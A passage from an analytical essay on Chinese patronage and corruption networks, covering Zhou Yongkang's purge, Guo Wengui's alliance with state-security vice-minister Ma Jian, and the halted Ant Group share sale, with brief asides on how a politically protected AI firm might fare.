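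Zhou also had jobs to offer. The court later named five people whose interests he had advanced, four of whom were officials or executives of state companies: CNPC's chief accountant, the Party secretary of the Liaohe oil field, the mayor of a coal-mining city in Shanxi province, and Jiang. They presumably wanted promotion more than contracts. A vice minister of police, Li Dongsheng, had reportedly helped the mayor's career, so the network could reward an official in a province where Zhou had never worked.

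Hardly any of the businesspeople dealt with Zhou directly. Keller and Wang found in *Farewell Comrades! Power Struggle and Elite Removal during Authoritarian Leadership Succession* that all but one of his known corrupt ties were with relatives or colleagues. A company could therefore depend on a patron at the top while knowing only his son.

### From the outer associates inward

The new leadership replaced the people in charge of the police before it went after Zhou. At the Party congress of November 2012, the Standing Committee shrank from nine seats to seven, and Meng Jianzhu, who succeeded Zhou as head of the political and legal commission, sat only on the wider Politburo. In December, Guo Shengkun became minister of public security. Guoguang Wu classes both men among officials who had ties to the former leader Jiang Zemin and his circle and had mostly worked outside the police. Also in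 December, investigators detained Li Chuncheng.

| Date | Person | Connection to Zhou |
|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | Li Chuncheng, deputy Party secretary of Sichuan | Rose under Zhou in Sichuan |
| First half of 2013 | Liu Han, chairman of Hanlong | Business partner of Zhou Bin |
| June 2013 | Guo Yongxiang, former vice governor of Sichuan | Former personal secretary |
| August 2013 | Wang Yongchun, vice president of CNPC | Subordinate of Jiang Jiemin |
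| September 2013 | Jiang Jiemin, head of the state companies commission | Protégé from the oil industry |
| 1 December 2013 | Zhou Bin and Zhou Feng | Son and nephew |
| Early December 2013, by press reports | Zhou Yongkang and his wife, Jia Xiaoye | |
| 20 December 2013 | Li Dongsheng, vice minister of public security | Subordinate in the police |

The Party did not confirm that it was investigating Zhou until 29 July 2014. By then, according to Reuters' sources, the authorities had detained or questioned more than 300 of his relatives and associates and seized assets worth at least 90 billion yuan. Wedeman sorted the targets of Xi's anti-corruption campaign into 19 clusters and counted 302 people in Zhou's, about twice as many as in any other.

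Keller and Wang tested whether the investigation moved from the edge of the network towards its centre. They collected the names of 119 people from press and government reports and recorded 187 ties, counting a tie wherever two people had reportedly taken part in the same corrupt activity. They then estimated each person's risk of arrest or investigation for each week from late 2011.

A person's risk of falling was about 0.27 per cent a week while all their associates were still free, and 1.26 per cent once at least one had fallen. Over a year, those rates would come to roughly one chance in eight and one in two. The sixteen people who fell before any of their known associates had 1.75 ties on average, compared with 3.36 for everyone else. Powerful people close to Zhou mostly fell after many of their own contacts had. Belonging to a people's congress (a Chinese legislature) gave no measurable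 protection.

Keller and Wang call this strategy encircling, and they think it suits a new leader who is not yet secure. He does not know who would defend his rival, and he can still back down if an attack on a minor figure meets too much resistance. Minor figures are also more likely to talk, because they know nobody important will rescue them. Their evidence helps the leader persuade his colleagues that the rival deserves to fall.

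Keller and Wang acknowledge that people with protectors in the new leadership may be missing from their data. None of the 119 had worked with Xi. Li Chuncheng also fits the theory rather poorly, because he had 19 ties, more than almost anyone, yet was the first senior official to fall. If investigators needed higher approval for each more senior target, the arrests might have followed a similar order without anyone planning it.

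Whatever the reason for the order, it is bad for businesspeople, who are usually easier to arrest than their patron, as Xu Ming was. Hua Bangsong, whose company supplied equipment to the oil industry and who was rumoured to hold shares for Zhou Bin, came under investigation in August 2013, more than three months before Zhou Bin was detained. An AI firm with a patron could be exposed through a supplier or local official who knew nothing about its technology. Investigators looking for bribes might then find the system by accident.

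But encircling a rival is slow, and Keller and Wang concede that it gives him time to organise a response, which is why police forces often arrest the leader of a gang first. A year passed between Li Chuncheng's fall and Zhou's reported detention. Zhou could watch his associates disappear and work out who was next, but he seems to have had no good use for the time. If the Party centre suspected that a faction had decisive AI, it would have a strong reason to detain the patron and the firm's engineers on the same day, even with less evidence and a greater risk of angering other leaders.

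### The closed trial

In March 2015 the president of the Supreme People's Court said Zhou's trial would be "open in accordance with the law", according to China Digital Times' *Former Security Chief to Face Open Trial* (2015). A court in Tianjin heard the case behind closed doors on 22 May, citing state secrets. State media announced the verdict on 11 June. Xinhua's *Zhou Yongkang sentenced to life in prison* (2015) reported that the court had convicted him of taking bribes, abusing his power and deliberately disclosing state secrets.

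Zhou personally accepted only 731,100 yuan in money and property, all of it from Jiang Jiemin. His wife and Zhou Bin accepted money and property worth about 129 million yuan from others, and the judges found that he learned of this afterwards. Zhou also abused his power by telling Jiang and Li Chuncheng to help other people's businesses, which illegally made about 2.14 billion yuan and cost the state 1.49 billion. The beneficiaries included Zhou Bin, Zhou Feng and Zhou's youngest brother, according to the South China Morning Post. The businesses' illegal gains were more than sixteen times the bribes to him and his family, so counting only the bribes would miss most of what Zhou's protection was worth.

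The secrets charge concerned six documents, five of them top secret, that Zhou gave to Cao Yongzheng. The financial magazine Caixin identified Cao as a mystic, and Zhou reportedly said he trusted Cao more than anyone else. Cao also shared in the illegal business gains. The court didn't reveal the documents' contents and found that the disclosure had no very serious consequences. The charge justified closing the trial, but it is weak evidence that Zhou was passing secrets to fellow plotters.

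The judges sentenced Zhou to life for bribery, seven years for abuse of power and four years for leaking state secrets, according to Chinascope's *Zhou Yongkang Sentenced to Life in Prison*. He pleaded guilty and said he would not appeal. In his final statement, which Zhengzhou Daily (2015) printed from Xinhua's Chinese report, he said that the people who bribed his family were really after his power. Bo Xilai had publicly contested his charges two years earlier, and the leadership may not have wanted that to happen again.

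Analysts quoted in *China: Zhou handed 'lenient' sentence in a bid for party unity* (2015) thought Xi was trying to calm an elite that his campaign had divided. In 2016 courts also sentenced two of Zhou's relatives, Zhou Bin to 18 years in prison and Jia Xiaoye to nine.

### A conspiracy, or corruption with a political use?

The verdict contained no political crime, but official accusations outside the courtroom grew steadily more political. Miller's *The Trouble with Factions* recounts a January 2015 Xinhua commentary that described a "secretaries gang" and a "petroleum gang" linked to Zhou. In March the Supreme People's Court accused Zhou and Bo of "non-organizational political activities". It did not explain the phrase, and a Central Party School professor told reporters he had never come across it, according to Xinhua's *SPC uses novel rhetoric in new corruption allegations* (2015). CCAS's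 *CHINA-INTERNAL* reported that by January 2016 the discipline commission was claiming that the investigations of Zhou and Ling Jihua had removed major hidden political threats.

Xi made his strongest accusation in October 2016. He told the Central Committee that Zhou, Bo, Ling and two generals, Guo Boxiong and Xu Caihou, had "all engaged in political conspiracy activities", according to Cary Huang's *Chinese president accuses fallen top officials of 'political conspiracies'*. A year later the head of China's securities regulator appeared to accuse Zhou, Bo and others of plotting to seize state power.

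These official statements do not describe a meeting, a plan or an order that involved all five, though their former posts would have made them a powerful group. Zhou had supervised the police, and the generals had been vice chairmen of the Central Military Commission. Ling had held Cai Qi's current post as director of the Central Committee's General Office, which controls access to the Party leader.

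"Political conspiracy" can mean something short of a coup. Party norms that the Central Committee adopted at the same October 2016 meeting use the phrase for a range of behaviour by a few unnamed senior officials, including pretending to obey, forming cliques and scheming for high positions. Zhou could have done all of that without planning to overthrow anyone. By this definition, much of the ordinary factional politics of the past thirty years would count as conspiracy.

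Zhou supported Bo in public when it was risky. On 8 March 2012, a week before Bo's dismissal, he joined the Chongqing delegation at the annual session of the national legislature. Miller noted at the time that Bo said the next day that his campaign against organised crime had been coordinated with Zhou's commission. Rumours then spread in Beijing that the two had attempted a coup. Radio Free Asia's *China Accuses Former Security Chief, Jailed Chongqing Boss of Unofficial Political Activity* suggests that the Supreme Court was alluding to these rumours, but calls them unconfirmed. Keller and Wang left Bo out of Zhou's network because no reliable source had confirmed the rumours.

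Bo's reported attempt to wiretap Zhou in Chongqing suggests that Bo did not entirely trust him. According to The Diplomat, Bloomberg reported that Zhou had spied on other top leaders, including Xi. If true, this would be a serious misuse of the police, but none of the charges the court announced concerned such spying.

Miller finds it hard to see the groups around Zhou, Ling and Xu Caihou as more than clusters of corrupt politicians. She writes that it is clear how Zhou's associates enriched one another, but not how they acted together to win power or change policy. Wedeman calls the talk of coup plots "feverish speculation" and thinks these networks probably wanted political power largely for the money and protection it brought. He also doubts that Xi urgently needed to destroy Zhou, because Bo, Zhou's likely successor as a faction leader, was already under arrest. In an earlier article,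 *Xi Jinping's Tiger Hunt* (2017), he argued that attacks on rivals may account for only a small part of the anti-corruption campaign.

Guoguang Wu places more weight on Xi's need for power. In Wu's view, Xi was a weak leader when he took office and needed control of the Ministry of Public Security even more urgently than control of the army. Removing Zhou and his followers gave him that control. Wu's account is compatible with Miller's and Wedeman's view of what Zhou's network was for, because a leader can use a true charge of corruption to remove someone he fears.

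That combination seems the most likely explanation, because the evidence of corruption is detailed and names the people who paid, and Xi clearly gained from the purge. Zhou may have planned to seize power, and a closed trial could have hidden this, but there is little public evidence of such a plan. Even without one, his network may have been dangerous to Xi, because officials who came together to make money could still have obeyed a political order from the man who protected them.

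### Why the police did not save him

Zhou had the best chance to use the police between Bo's dismissal in March 2012 and his own retirement that November, while he was still on the Standing Committee and headed the political and legal commission. Only rumours suggest that he tried to use armed police against his colleagues. He may have been unwilling, or he may have doubted that officers would obey while the army answered to someone else.

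After November Zhou had no authority to give the order. His former subordinates now depended on Meng, Guo and ultimately Xi for promotion, and some of them changed sides. Fu Zhenghua became Beijing's police chief in 2010, when Zhou was in charge. Xi reportedly chose him to lead the special team that investigated Zhou, and later promoted him to the second-highest post in the ministry. Huang Ming, who had looked after Zhou's relatives, also kept his career. Guoguang Wu lists such defectors first among the groups in the police who made the purge possible. Xi's trust in them did not last, and he moved both men out of the ministry in 2018.

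Zhou had also expected protection from an unwritten rule that the Party did not prosecute people who had served on the Standing Committee. Breaking it was risky for Xi, and ChinaFile's *Zhou Yongkang's Downfall* infers from the long delay before the announcement that he had met strong resistance. Xi reportedly got the other six Standing Committee members and both his predecessors to agree before he went ahead. Zhou reportedly went to Xi twice to plead for leniency. His last public appearance before his trial was on 1 October 2013, when he visited his old university and urged the students to unite behind Xi.

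The other men Xi accused of conspiracy were in a similar position. Bo had fallen before Xi took office, the two generals had retired by the time investigators detained them, and Ling had already lost the General Office. RANE's *China's Anti-Corruption Drive Pushes Ahead* (2013) observed, while Zhou was still free, that retirement made him a more attractive target. A patron who still held his post might have been much harder to remove, but we cannot tell from these cases how much harder.

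A patron's retirement date matters as much to a firm as his rank. Zhou's protection had been worth billions of yuan to his family's business partners, but within about a year of leaving office he could not keep his own son out of custody. Xi took over Zhou's police by controlling who appointed and promoted the officers. To take over an AI system on a private firm's computers, he would instead have had to seize the machines or win over the people who could operate them.

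## Guo Wengui and the state security vice-minister Ma Jian, 2006–2018

The property developer Guo Wengui was allied with Ma Jian, a vice minister at the Ministry of State Security, which runs China's foreign intelligence and counter-intelligence. Xu Ming and the Zhou family's partners mostly bought contracts, loans and the release of detainees, but Guo could also get intelligence officers to visit a competitor and tell him to drop a deal. Ma ranked well below Bo Xilai and Zhou Yongkang, yet for about six years his officers helped Guo beat rival bidders, a state company and the head of a national regulator.

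Guo started out in Zhengzhou, where he built a skyscraper in the 1990s and took out 588 million yuan in state bank loans that went bad. By November 2007 the debt had grown to 717 million yuan, and nobody would buy it at auction for 273 million. A former business partner, Qu Long, said officials then let Guo buy it back for 100 million. By then Guo had moved most of his business to Beijing. In 2014 a rich list ranked him 74th in China.

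### The Olympic plot

In 2002 one of Guo's companies, Morgan Investment, agreed to pay the Beijing land bureau 360 million yuan for a plot about 500 metres from the future Olympic stadium. The project stalled because the city wanted the plans changed to suit the Olympic park and a dispute with the contractor stopped work. In October 2005 the bureau revoked Morgan's rights to the land because the company had not paid in full. Morgan sued and lost, according to Caixin's *Tycoon Said to Bring Down a Deputy Mayor* (2015).

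Guo asked Liu Zhihua, the deputy mayor in charge of land use and Olympic construction, to reverse the decision, and Liu refused. In May 2006 two other companies bought the plot for 1.76 billion yuan, nearly five times the old price. Two weeks later investigators detained Liu and the chairman of one of the buyers.

Caixin's sources said Guo had reported Liu to the central government and handed over a 60-minute video of Liu's corrupt dealings and extramarital affairs. The video reached the top leaders, and the discipline commission acted quickly. In September the city cancelled the resale. Guo's company soon got the land back for the original 360 million yuan, 1.4 billion less than the other buyers had agreed to pay, and built the Pangu Plaza complex there.

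Liu was corrupt, so Guo did not need to invent anything about him. A court found that Liu had taken about 6.97 million yuan in bribes between 1999 and 2006 and gave him a suspended death sentence (China Daily, *Beijing vice mayor given suspended death penalty*, 2008). A higher court rejected his appeal three months later (China Daily, 2009). In removing Liu, the discipline commission did its job and also helped Guo win a land dispute. The leaders who watched the video may not have known or cared what Guo stood to gain.

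Guo very probably helped to bring Liu down, but Ma's part in this is much less certain. Several of Caixin's sources said that Ma, then an assistant minister, helped Guo get the video, but the dates conflict. Another source told Caixin that the two men first met around 2006, the year of Liu's arrest. Ma later said he began helping Guo in 2008, while the court that convicted him dated the help from 1999.

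### The takeover of Minzu Securities

The evidence is much better for Guo's next big project, the purchase of a small Beijing brokerage called Minzu Securities, and includes court testimony from a businessman whom Ma's officers had pushed aside. In 2008 Guo told a consultant at his company Beijing Zenith to arrange the takeover with Minzu's chairman. Both later testified that Guo had promised them that his "good friend" Ma would remove obstacles and competitors, according to Caixin's *Former Staffers of Guo Wengui Confess in Coercive Takeover*.

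Guo first wanted a 6.81 per cent stake held by a bank in Hebei, the province around Beijing. Orient Group had first claim on these shares. Its chairman, Zhang Hongwei, testified that Orient had already agreed to buy them and set aside the money when Zenith appeared as a rival. A state security official then told Orient not to compete and pressed it "to give up the deal on grounds of national security". Orient withdrew, and Zenith bought the stake in 2009 for 291 million yuan.

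Guo also had help inside Hebei from Zhang Yue, who headed the province's political and legal commission, the local counterpart of the body Zhou Yongkang ran in Beijing. Caixin's *Tycoon Guo Wengui’s Power Play in Netting Securities Firm* (2017) cites a source close to the later investigation of Zhang, who said Zhang intervened in the bank's sale on Zenith's behalf.

Control of Minzu depended on a much larger stake, the 61.25 per cent held by the state company Capital Airports Holding. Li Jiaxiang, who headed the civil aviation regulator that oversaw the company, wanted to sell to a financial institution and turned Guo down. At Guo's request, Ma met Li and urged him to accept the offer for the sake of national security. According to a source at a state investment company that also wanted the shares, Li gave way under pressure.

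Capital Airports then set the conditions of sale that Zenith demanded, so that nobody else qualified. In January 2011 Zenith, the only bidder, bought the stake for 1.6 billion yuan. Guo's consultant testified that with the ministry backing Zenith, Capital Airports "didn't dare to oppose".

A person in the securities industry told Caixin that Ma's officers met Minzu's main shareholders, identified themselves, and said that Guo's company was their partner and that they hoped for lower prices. The request was apparently polite, but it was probably still threatening because it came from the secret police.

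Caixin describes both stakes as cheap, but the published figures don't clearly support this. The Beijing Equity Exchange valued the whole of Minzu at 2.5 billion yuan, which would make the larger stake worth about 1.53 billion, slightly less than Guo paid. The price of the smaller stake implied that the whole company was worth nearly 4.3 billion. Ma helped Guo mainly by keeping away other bidders, who might have paid much more for control of a licensed brokerage.

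By 2014 Zenith owned 84.4 per cent of Minzu. Prosecutors put Zenith's illegal gains from the takeover at 11.9 billion yuan and said Guo had Minzu's executives embezzle 2.05 billion yuan for his other companies. Sources close to the securities regulator's investigation said the embezzled money belonged to clients and went out as loans through a bank and a trust company.

Qu Long, the former partner, tried to stop the takeover. He told the discipline commission that Guo and Ma were using the security ministry to rig the sale, and that the ministry had asked in official letters for the shares to be sold to Guo cheaply. Qu later wrote that Guo telephoned him, knew all about the complaint and threatened him.

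In March 2011 Hebei police seized Qu in Beijing on suspicion of possessing guns. His family said a state security official and several of Guo's employees accompanied the police. The share transfer from Capital Airports went through the next day. A month later a Hebei court sentenced Qu to 15 years for embezzling 855 million yuan. If Qu was telling the truth about the telephone call, someone had leaked his complaint to the man he had accused, and the discipline commission could not protect its informant.

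A smaller dispute shows how Ma could overrule police who did not work for him. Guo had helped a businessman, Zhao Yunan, get bail in return for a promise of assets worth 400 million yuan. A creditor in Henan later accused Zhao of fraud in a separate case, and police in the city of Jiaozuo detained him and then let him go. According to the creditor, Ma had sent officials to tell the police that Zhao was a secret agent of the state, a kind of claim that local police have no safe way to check.

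### Ma's confession and sentence

On 19 April 2017 a 25-minute video appeared online in which a man said to be Ma described his work for Guo. He said he had pressed Li Jiaxiang over the Minzu shares, asked Zhang Yue to investigate Qu, and sent Hebei officials notices citing national security to advance that investigation. He also said he had ordered security departments to delete unfavourable reports about Guo from the internet and had sent people to threaten a journalist and a newspaper. He said his influence had helped Guo avoid hundreds of millions of yuan in fines for breaking Beijing's building rules.

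In return, Ma said, Guo gave him bribes worth more than 60 million yuan between 2008 and 2014. These included two properties in Hong Kong and over 3 million yuan in cash. Guo lent Ma and his relatives money to buy six flats and ten offices in Guo's developments, then bought the properties back, giving the family a profit of 20 million yuan. Guo also brought Ma art from abroad and paid for family trips, work on Ma's house and Ma's daughter's rent in the United States.

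Ma had been in custody for more than two years and was still awaiting trial when the video came out. Nobody has established when he recorded it or under what pressure. Gan, in *How a powerful tycoon had a Chinese spy master in his pocket*, called it only a video "said to be" his confession. It appeared on the day China's foreign ministry announced that Interpol had issued a notice for Guo's arrest. The authorities had a motive to discredit Guo, because he had been accusing senior Party officials of corruption for months.

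Other sources support several details of the confession. Caixin had published Qu's account of the rigged sale two years before the video, and Zhang Hongwei later described in court what an officer had told him. According to *Billionaire gadfly stares down Beijing*, a newspaper profile reposted by MCLC, an acquaintance was present when Guo took calls from Ma. But Ma's interrogators could have fitted his confession to accusations already in print, Zhang was testifying in a case the state wanted to win, and Caixin and Guo have been in a legal fight. Even so, the account of the Minzu takeover is probably right in outline, though the exact sums are less reliable.

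On 27 December 2018 a court in Dalian sentenced Ma to life in prison. It found that he had taken 109 million yuan in bribes and had sent officers to threaten Minzu's shareholders (Brown, *Ex-Vice Minister of State Security Ma Jian Gets Life in Prison*, 2018). He and his family had also made more than 49 million yuan by insider trading connected with the deal. Ma pleaded guilty and said he would not appeal. The court fined him 50.5 million yuan and confiscated his property (South China Morning Post, *One of China’s former top spy chiefs gets life sentence*). It called his collusion with Guo "particularly serious" (DW, *China's ex-deputy spy chief sentenced to life*, 2018).

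### Guo's flight and American conviction

Guo had left China by 2014, before Ma's arrest, and later settled in New York. The United States did not act on the Interpol notice. Caixin (2019) reported that the Chinese authorities had frozen his mainland assets and sold many of them, including Pangu Plaza. Five of his employees pleaded guilty in Dalian, but the authorities could not detain Guo himself.

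In America Guo became a loud critic of the Communist Party and raised money from people who shared his views. The FBI arrested him in 2023. On 29 June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan sentenced him to 30 years for a fraud that cost more than 1,000 people hundreds of millions of dollars, according to NPR's *Chinese billionaire Guo Wengui gets 30 years in U.S. prison* (2026). MLex's *Exiled Chinese businessman appeals US conviction, 30-year prison sentence* (2026) reported in July that he has filed a notice of appeal against the conviction and the sentence. The American case concerned his followers' money and proves nothing about Minzu, but it makes Guo an unreliable witness in his own defence.

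### Why such partnerships hold, and why they break

Neither Guo nor Ma could have sued the other for breaking a promise. In *The Emergence of Mafia-like Business Systems in China*, Rithmire and Chen (2021) examine what holds such bargains together. They describe a kind of large private business group that they consider closer to a mafia than to a normal firm. These groups live by plunder and concealment, and they survive partly by manipulating the financial system and partly through "mutual endangerment" with officials.

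Rithmire's book *Precarious Ties* (2023) applies the idea to China, Malaysia and Indonesia. Under mutual alignment, a regime gives capitalists reasons to invest in growth. Under mutual endangerment, politicians and businesspeople are so entangled in corrupt dealings that each has a stake in keeping the other powerful, according to Georgetown University's summary of her talk, *Precarious Ties* (2024). She thinks mutual endangerment grows out of distrust. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations describes it as shared illegality used to guarantee safety.

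Guo and Ma's partnership fits this description well. Guo knew which flats Ma's family had bought and sold, and Ma knew how Guo had won Minzu. Neither could have reported the other without exposing himself. Each favour added to what both men knew, so leaving became more dangerous over time. They did not need to like each other or want the same things for China.

Guo seems to have preferred to have a hold over other officials without their having one over him. Caixin's sources said he secretly filmed them living in luxury and having affairs at his hotels so that he could blackmail them later. Liu Zhihua had no comparable hold over Guo, so he could not threaten him in return.

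But mutual endangerment restrains only the people who are party to the bargain. Orient's chairman, Qu and the creditor in Henan all knew something damaging and had no reason to protect Ma. Ma and Guo could silence some of them, but doing so meant committing more crimes, which even more people knew about.

Guo's most damaging quarrel was with Li You, chief executive of Founder Group, a state-owned technology conglomerate. Li had helped Guo raise money for Minzu, and Guo had introduced Li to Ma. In August 2014 Founder's brokerage took over Minzu in exchange for shares. Guo's stake in the merged company was worth nearly 20 billion yuan by December, but Founder refused him the five board seats he wanted. Each side accused the other of wrongdoing, and Li wrote to the authorities about Guo. Police detained Li on 4 January 2015, and the discipline commission detained Ma about three days later.

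Li's letters may have hastened Ma's fall, but the Party was already investigating the security services widely. Guo had gone abroad before the merger dispute ended, perhaps because he saw trouble coming. Once Ma was in custody, the threat of exposure no longer held the two men together. Ma was ruined whatever Guo said, and he could hope for better treatment if he talked.

Guo lost his protection once Ma was gone. The securities regulator opened an investigation into Minzu in September 2015. The discipline commission began investigating Zhang Yue the following April, and by 2017, according to Qu's wife, the Supreme Court was reviewing Qu's conviction.

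An AI founder and a patron who hid a powerful system from the Party centre would endanger each other in much the same way, since either could destroy the other by reporting it. Like Qu, their engineers would know enough to endanger them both and might have little to gain from staying quiet.

### How far Ma's protection reached

This case is strong evidence that the Party-state does not use its leverage over firms as a single actor. The Ministry of State Security has no formal say over share sales and does not appear in the earlier table of levers over AI firms. Ma nonetheless used its name on behalf of a private businessman to change what a bank, an airport company, a regulator and a provincial police force did. The officials he dealt with could not easily check whether national security was really at stake. Refusing Ma put them at personal risk, while giving in mostly harmed the state.

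People gave way to the claim that a minor brokerage mattered to China's security, though few could have believed it. A similar claim would be easier to believe about an AI firm, and could protect it from regulators much as an army contract might.

The arrangement also lasted a long time. Nearly four years passed between Qu's arrest and Ma's, whereas Bo lost his post much sooner after Beijing reportedly traced the tap on Hu Jintao's call. Guo and Ma are not known to have spied on the Party leader, and they took money from institutions that could afford to lose it. The Party centre may have tolerated them or may not have been paying attention.

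Nothing in the charges or the confession suggests that either man tried to influence who ruled China. Ma was not among the five officials whom Xi accused of political conspiracy in 2016. Guo told the American judge that he had come to the United States to destroy the Communist Party, but while in China he had used its officials to get land and shares. When he wanted to remove a deputy mayor, he had to persuade the top leaders to do it. Ma could frighten people who did not dare to check his claims with Beijing, but that would not have worked on the top leaders.

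## Ant Group's blocked share sale and its hidden investors, 2020–2021

Guo Wengui's protection depended mainly on one vice minister, but far more people had an interest in the success of Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba. State funds, business friends and relatives of retired Party leaders owned part of his financial technology company, Ant Group, and expected to profit from the public share sale it planned for November 2020. The authorities stopped the sale two days before trading was due to begin.

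### The sale and the suspension

Ant grew out of Alipay, a payment service that Alibaba set up in 2004. According to Ant Group's *H Share IPO*, the prospectus for the Hong Kong part of the sale, more than a billion people a year used the Alipay app. It handled 118 trillion yuan of payments in mainland China in the year to June 2020. Consumers and small businesses owed 2.1 trillion yuan on loans arranged through Ant, but Ant's subsidiaries had lent only about 2 per cent of this. Banks and other investors funded the rest and carried most of the risk, while Ant earned a fee.

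Ant planned to sell about 11 per cent of the enlarged company in Shanghai and Hong Kong. *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020) put the expected proceeds at about $37 billion, more than any previous share sale had raised, and the company's value at about $315 billion.

Ma owned only 8.8 per cent of Ant but controlled a majority of its votes (Yang, 2020). Two partnerships held just over half the shares, a small company called Hangzhou Yunbo decided how those shares were voted, and Ma had the final say in Yunbo. Yunbo had no claim to the profits on the shares, so when Ma sold 66 per cent of it to three Ant executives in August 2020, they paid less than a million dollars in total.

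On 24 October Ma told a conference of bankers and regulators in Shanghai that China's financial supervision was outdated and that its banks had a "pawnshop mentality". China's vice president, Wang Qishan, had sent the same conference a recorded speech urging the industry to avoid speculation and prevent risks.

On 2 November the government published rules that would have made Ant fund at least 30 per cent of the consumer loans it arranged. If this had applied to all the consumer credit on its platform, Ant would have had to fund about 510 billion yuan, up from roughly 34 billion. The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing the next day. According to its *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), regulators had called in Ma and Ant's two top executives, the rules on financial technology had changed, and Ant might no longer qualify to list. Ant then called off the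 Hong Kong listing too. In official answers, the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2021) described the cancellation as a decision by Ant and its underwriters, and said it respected that decision.

Four financial regulators called Ant in again in December. They accused it of poor governance, exploiting gaps between rules, shutting out rivals and harming consumers, according to the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*.

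Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021) translates the restructuring programme that followed in April. Ant would apply to become a financial holding company, which would bring all its financial businesses under regulators' supervision. It would also separate Alipay from its lending products, end its "information monopoly" over personal credit data and shrink its money-market fund.

The business magazine Caijing reported in August 2026 that Ant's valuation had fallen from 2.1 trillion yuan just before the blocked sale to 567.1 billion in 2023. But Ant survived. Its international arm raised about $1.2 billion in July 2026, and Ant now develops its own AI models, according to CKGSB Knowledge's *Ant Group's Quiet Return* (2026).

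### The families behind the funds

In February 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported another reason for the suspension (republished by Kanebridge News). More than a dozen Chinese officials and government advisers told the newspaper that the central government had investigated Ant's owners in the weeks before the planned sale, starting before Ma's speech. The investigators reportedly found that the prospectus obscured how complex the ownership was. The newspaper wrote that some of the people who stood to gain had links to "political families that represent a potential challenge to President Xi".

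One of these investors was Boyu Capital, a private equity firm whose founders include Jiang Zhicheng, grandson of the former leader Jiang Zemin. In 2012 Jiang Zhicheng had helped Ma negotiate the purchase of half of Yahoo's stake in Alibaba. Boyu and three state-backed investors financed part of the deal and together received nearly 5 per cent of Alibaba, a stake that rose sharply in value when the company listed in New York two years later.

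Li Botan also invested in Ant. His father-in-law, Jia Qinglin, sat on the Standing Committee until 2012 and was close to Jiang Zemin. Li helped found a private club near the Forbidden City where princelings met their patrons. His company, Beijing Zhaode, held its Ant shares through three layers of investment vehicles, according to The Hindu's *‘Political links’ led to China blocking Jack Ma’s record IPO*. Neither newspaper gave the size of his stake.

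The officials also complained about less political investors. Wang Xiaoxing, a property developer, had raised money from online lending schemes that later collapsed and cost many people their savings. She had then bought into Ant through a fund set up by an investment bank.

An Ant spokesman replied that the prospectus and public business registration records fully disclosed the shareholding structure. Jiang Zhicheng and the other investors declined to comment.

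### How layers of ownership hide an investor

The Wall Street Journal traced Boyu's investment through commercial records:

1. Boyu, based in Hong Kong, set up a subsidiary in Shanghai.
2. The subsidiary invested in a Shanghai investment firm.
3. That firm invested in a private equity partnership called Beijing Jingguan Investment Center.
4. Beijing Jingguan bought shares in Ant in 2016 and again in 2018.

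Ant's prospectus lists only the last of these owners, Beijing Jingguan, which it shows as the tenth-largest shareholder, with 0.92 per cent. A note describes it as "a China-based limited partnership engaged in investment activities". Unlike the notes on most of the other Chinese funds, this one does not name whoever manages or controls the fund.

The spokesman's answer and the officials' complaint can therefore both be accurate. A business register shows who directly owns a company, so finding out who ultimately profits requires looking up each owner's owners in turn. Partnerships make this harder, because the partner who runs one may be entitled to little of its profit. If the last person in the chain has privately agreed to hold the investment for somebody else, no register will show it.

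Each layer also makes the stake look smaller. Someone who owned half of a fund that owned a tenth of Beijing Jingguan would have held less than 0.05 per cent of Ant. A stake that small would be easy to miss on a shareholder list, but it would have been worth more than $110 million at the Hong Kong offer price.

Boyu also had a commercial reason for the layers, because Chinese rules restricted ownership of payment services from outside the mainland and a Hong Kong firm could not easily buy in directly. Caixin's *Who Will Get Rich or Richer from Ant Group’s $30 Billion IPO?* (2020) named both Boyu and Jiang Zhicheng ten weeks before the planned listing. The investigators therefore did not need a secret inquiry to learn that Boyu had a stake, though they may have worked out how it held the stake and how much it was worth.

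It is also unclear how much the Jiang family would have made. Beijing Jingguan's shares were worth about $2.3 billion at the offer price, but the published reports do not say how much of the partnership Boyu owned, or how Boyu would have divided its profit between Jiang Zhicheng and the people whose money it managed.

### Why the centre stopped the sale

Financial risk is the best documented of the possible explanations. The central bank issued rules for financial holding companies shortly before the planned sale, and Euromoney's *Are new People’s Bank of China rules an anti-Ant thing?* called them long overdue. In Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy, *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* judged the December demands "too technical to be persecution". If Ant's borrowers had defaulted in large numbers, state banks would have borne much of the loss.

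But the risk was also known, and the securities authorities had still approved the sale within a month. Euromoney's *Spinning Ant’s IPO* notes that officials had spent months drafting rules aimed at companies like Ant, and asks why they waited until the last minute to act.

Ma's speech explains the timing better. Elegant and Chandler cite a Reuters report that the speech angered several senior regulators and prompted new investigations into Ant. An analyst they quoted thought the regulators wanted to show Ma they were not afraid of him. But the speech came too late to explain why officials had begun drafting the rules or, if the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, why they were examining Ant's shareholders.

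Competition policy seems to have mattered more after the suspension than in the decision to suspend. The agencies that summoned Ant were all financial regulators, and the competition campaign became public only after the suspension. In December the market regulator announced that it was investigating whether Alibaba forced merchants to choose between it and a competitor. In April officials met 34 other technology companies, as Pekingnology's *On Ant Group and 34 tech companies* (2021) describes. The demands made of Ant in its restructuring also covered competition.

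The evidence that Xi wanted to keep money from going to rival families comes almost entirely from anonymous officials. There were many of them, which makes the claim somewhat more credible, but they spoke three months after the suspension, when it had already damaged China's reputation with investors. Euromoney thought the story well sourced but suspected spin. A banker told the magazine that financial officials wanted to present their work as serving Xi's political objectives.

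One piece of evidence that officials were worried about who owned Ant dates from before the suspension. On the day of Ma's speech, Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the central bank, told a Beijing forum that some companies had "blindly expanded" into finance with complex ownership structures and false capital. People close to the bank said he meant Ant. But Pan was complaining about opaque financing and did not mention political families. The regulators' published demands did not mention them either, although officials expected Ant's restructuring to let regulators vet its main shareholders and the sources of their money.

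Other outside investors also stood to gain much more than the families. The national pension fund held 2.94 per cent of Ant, more than three times Beijing Jingguan's stake, so blocking the sale cost the state a good deal of money too.

Together, the financial risk and the speech were probably enough to stop the sale. The shareholders gave Xi another reason to stop it and made him less likely to let it go ahead in some milder form. There is not enough evidence to say he would have allowed it if Boyu and Li Botan had not invested.

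### Ma's call to Bordeaux

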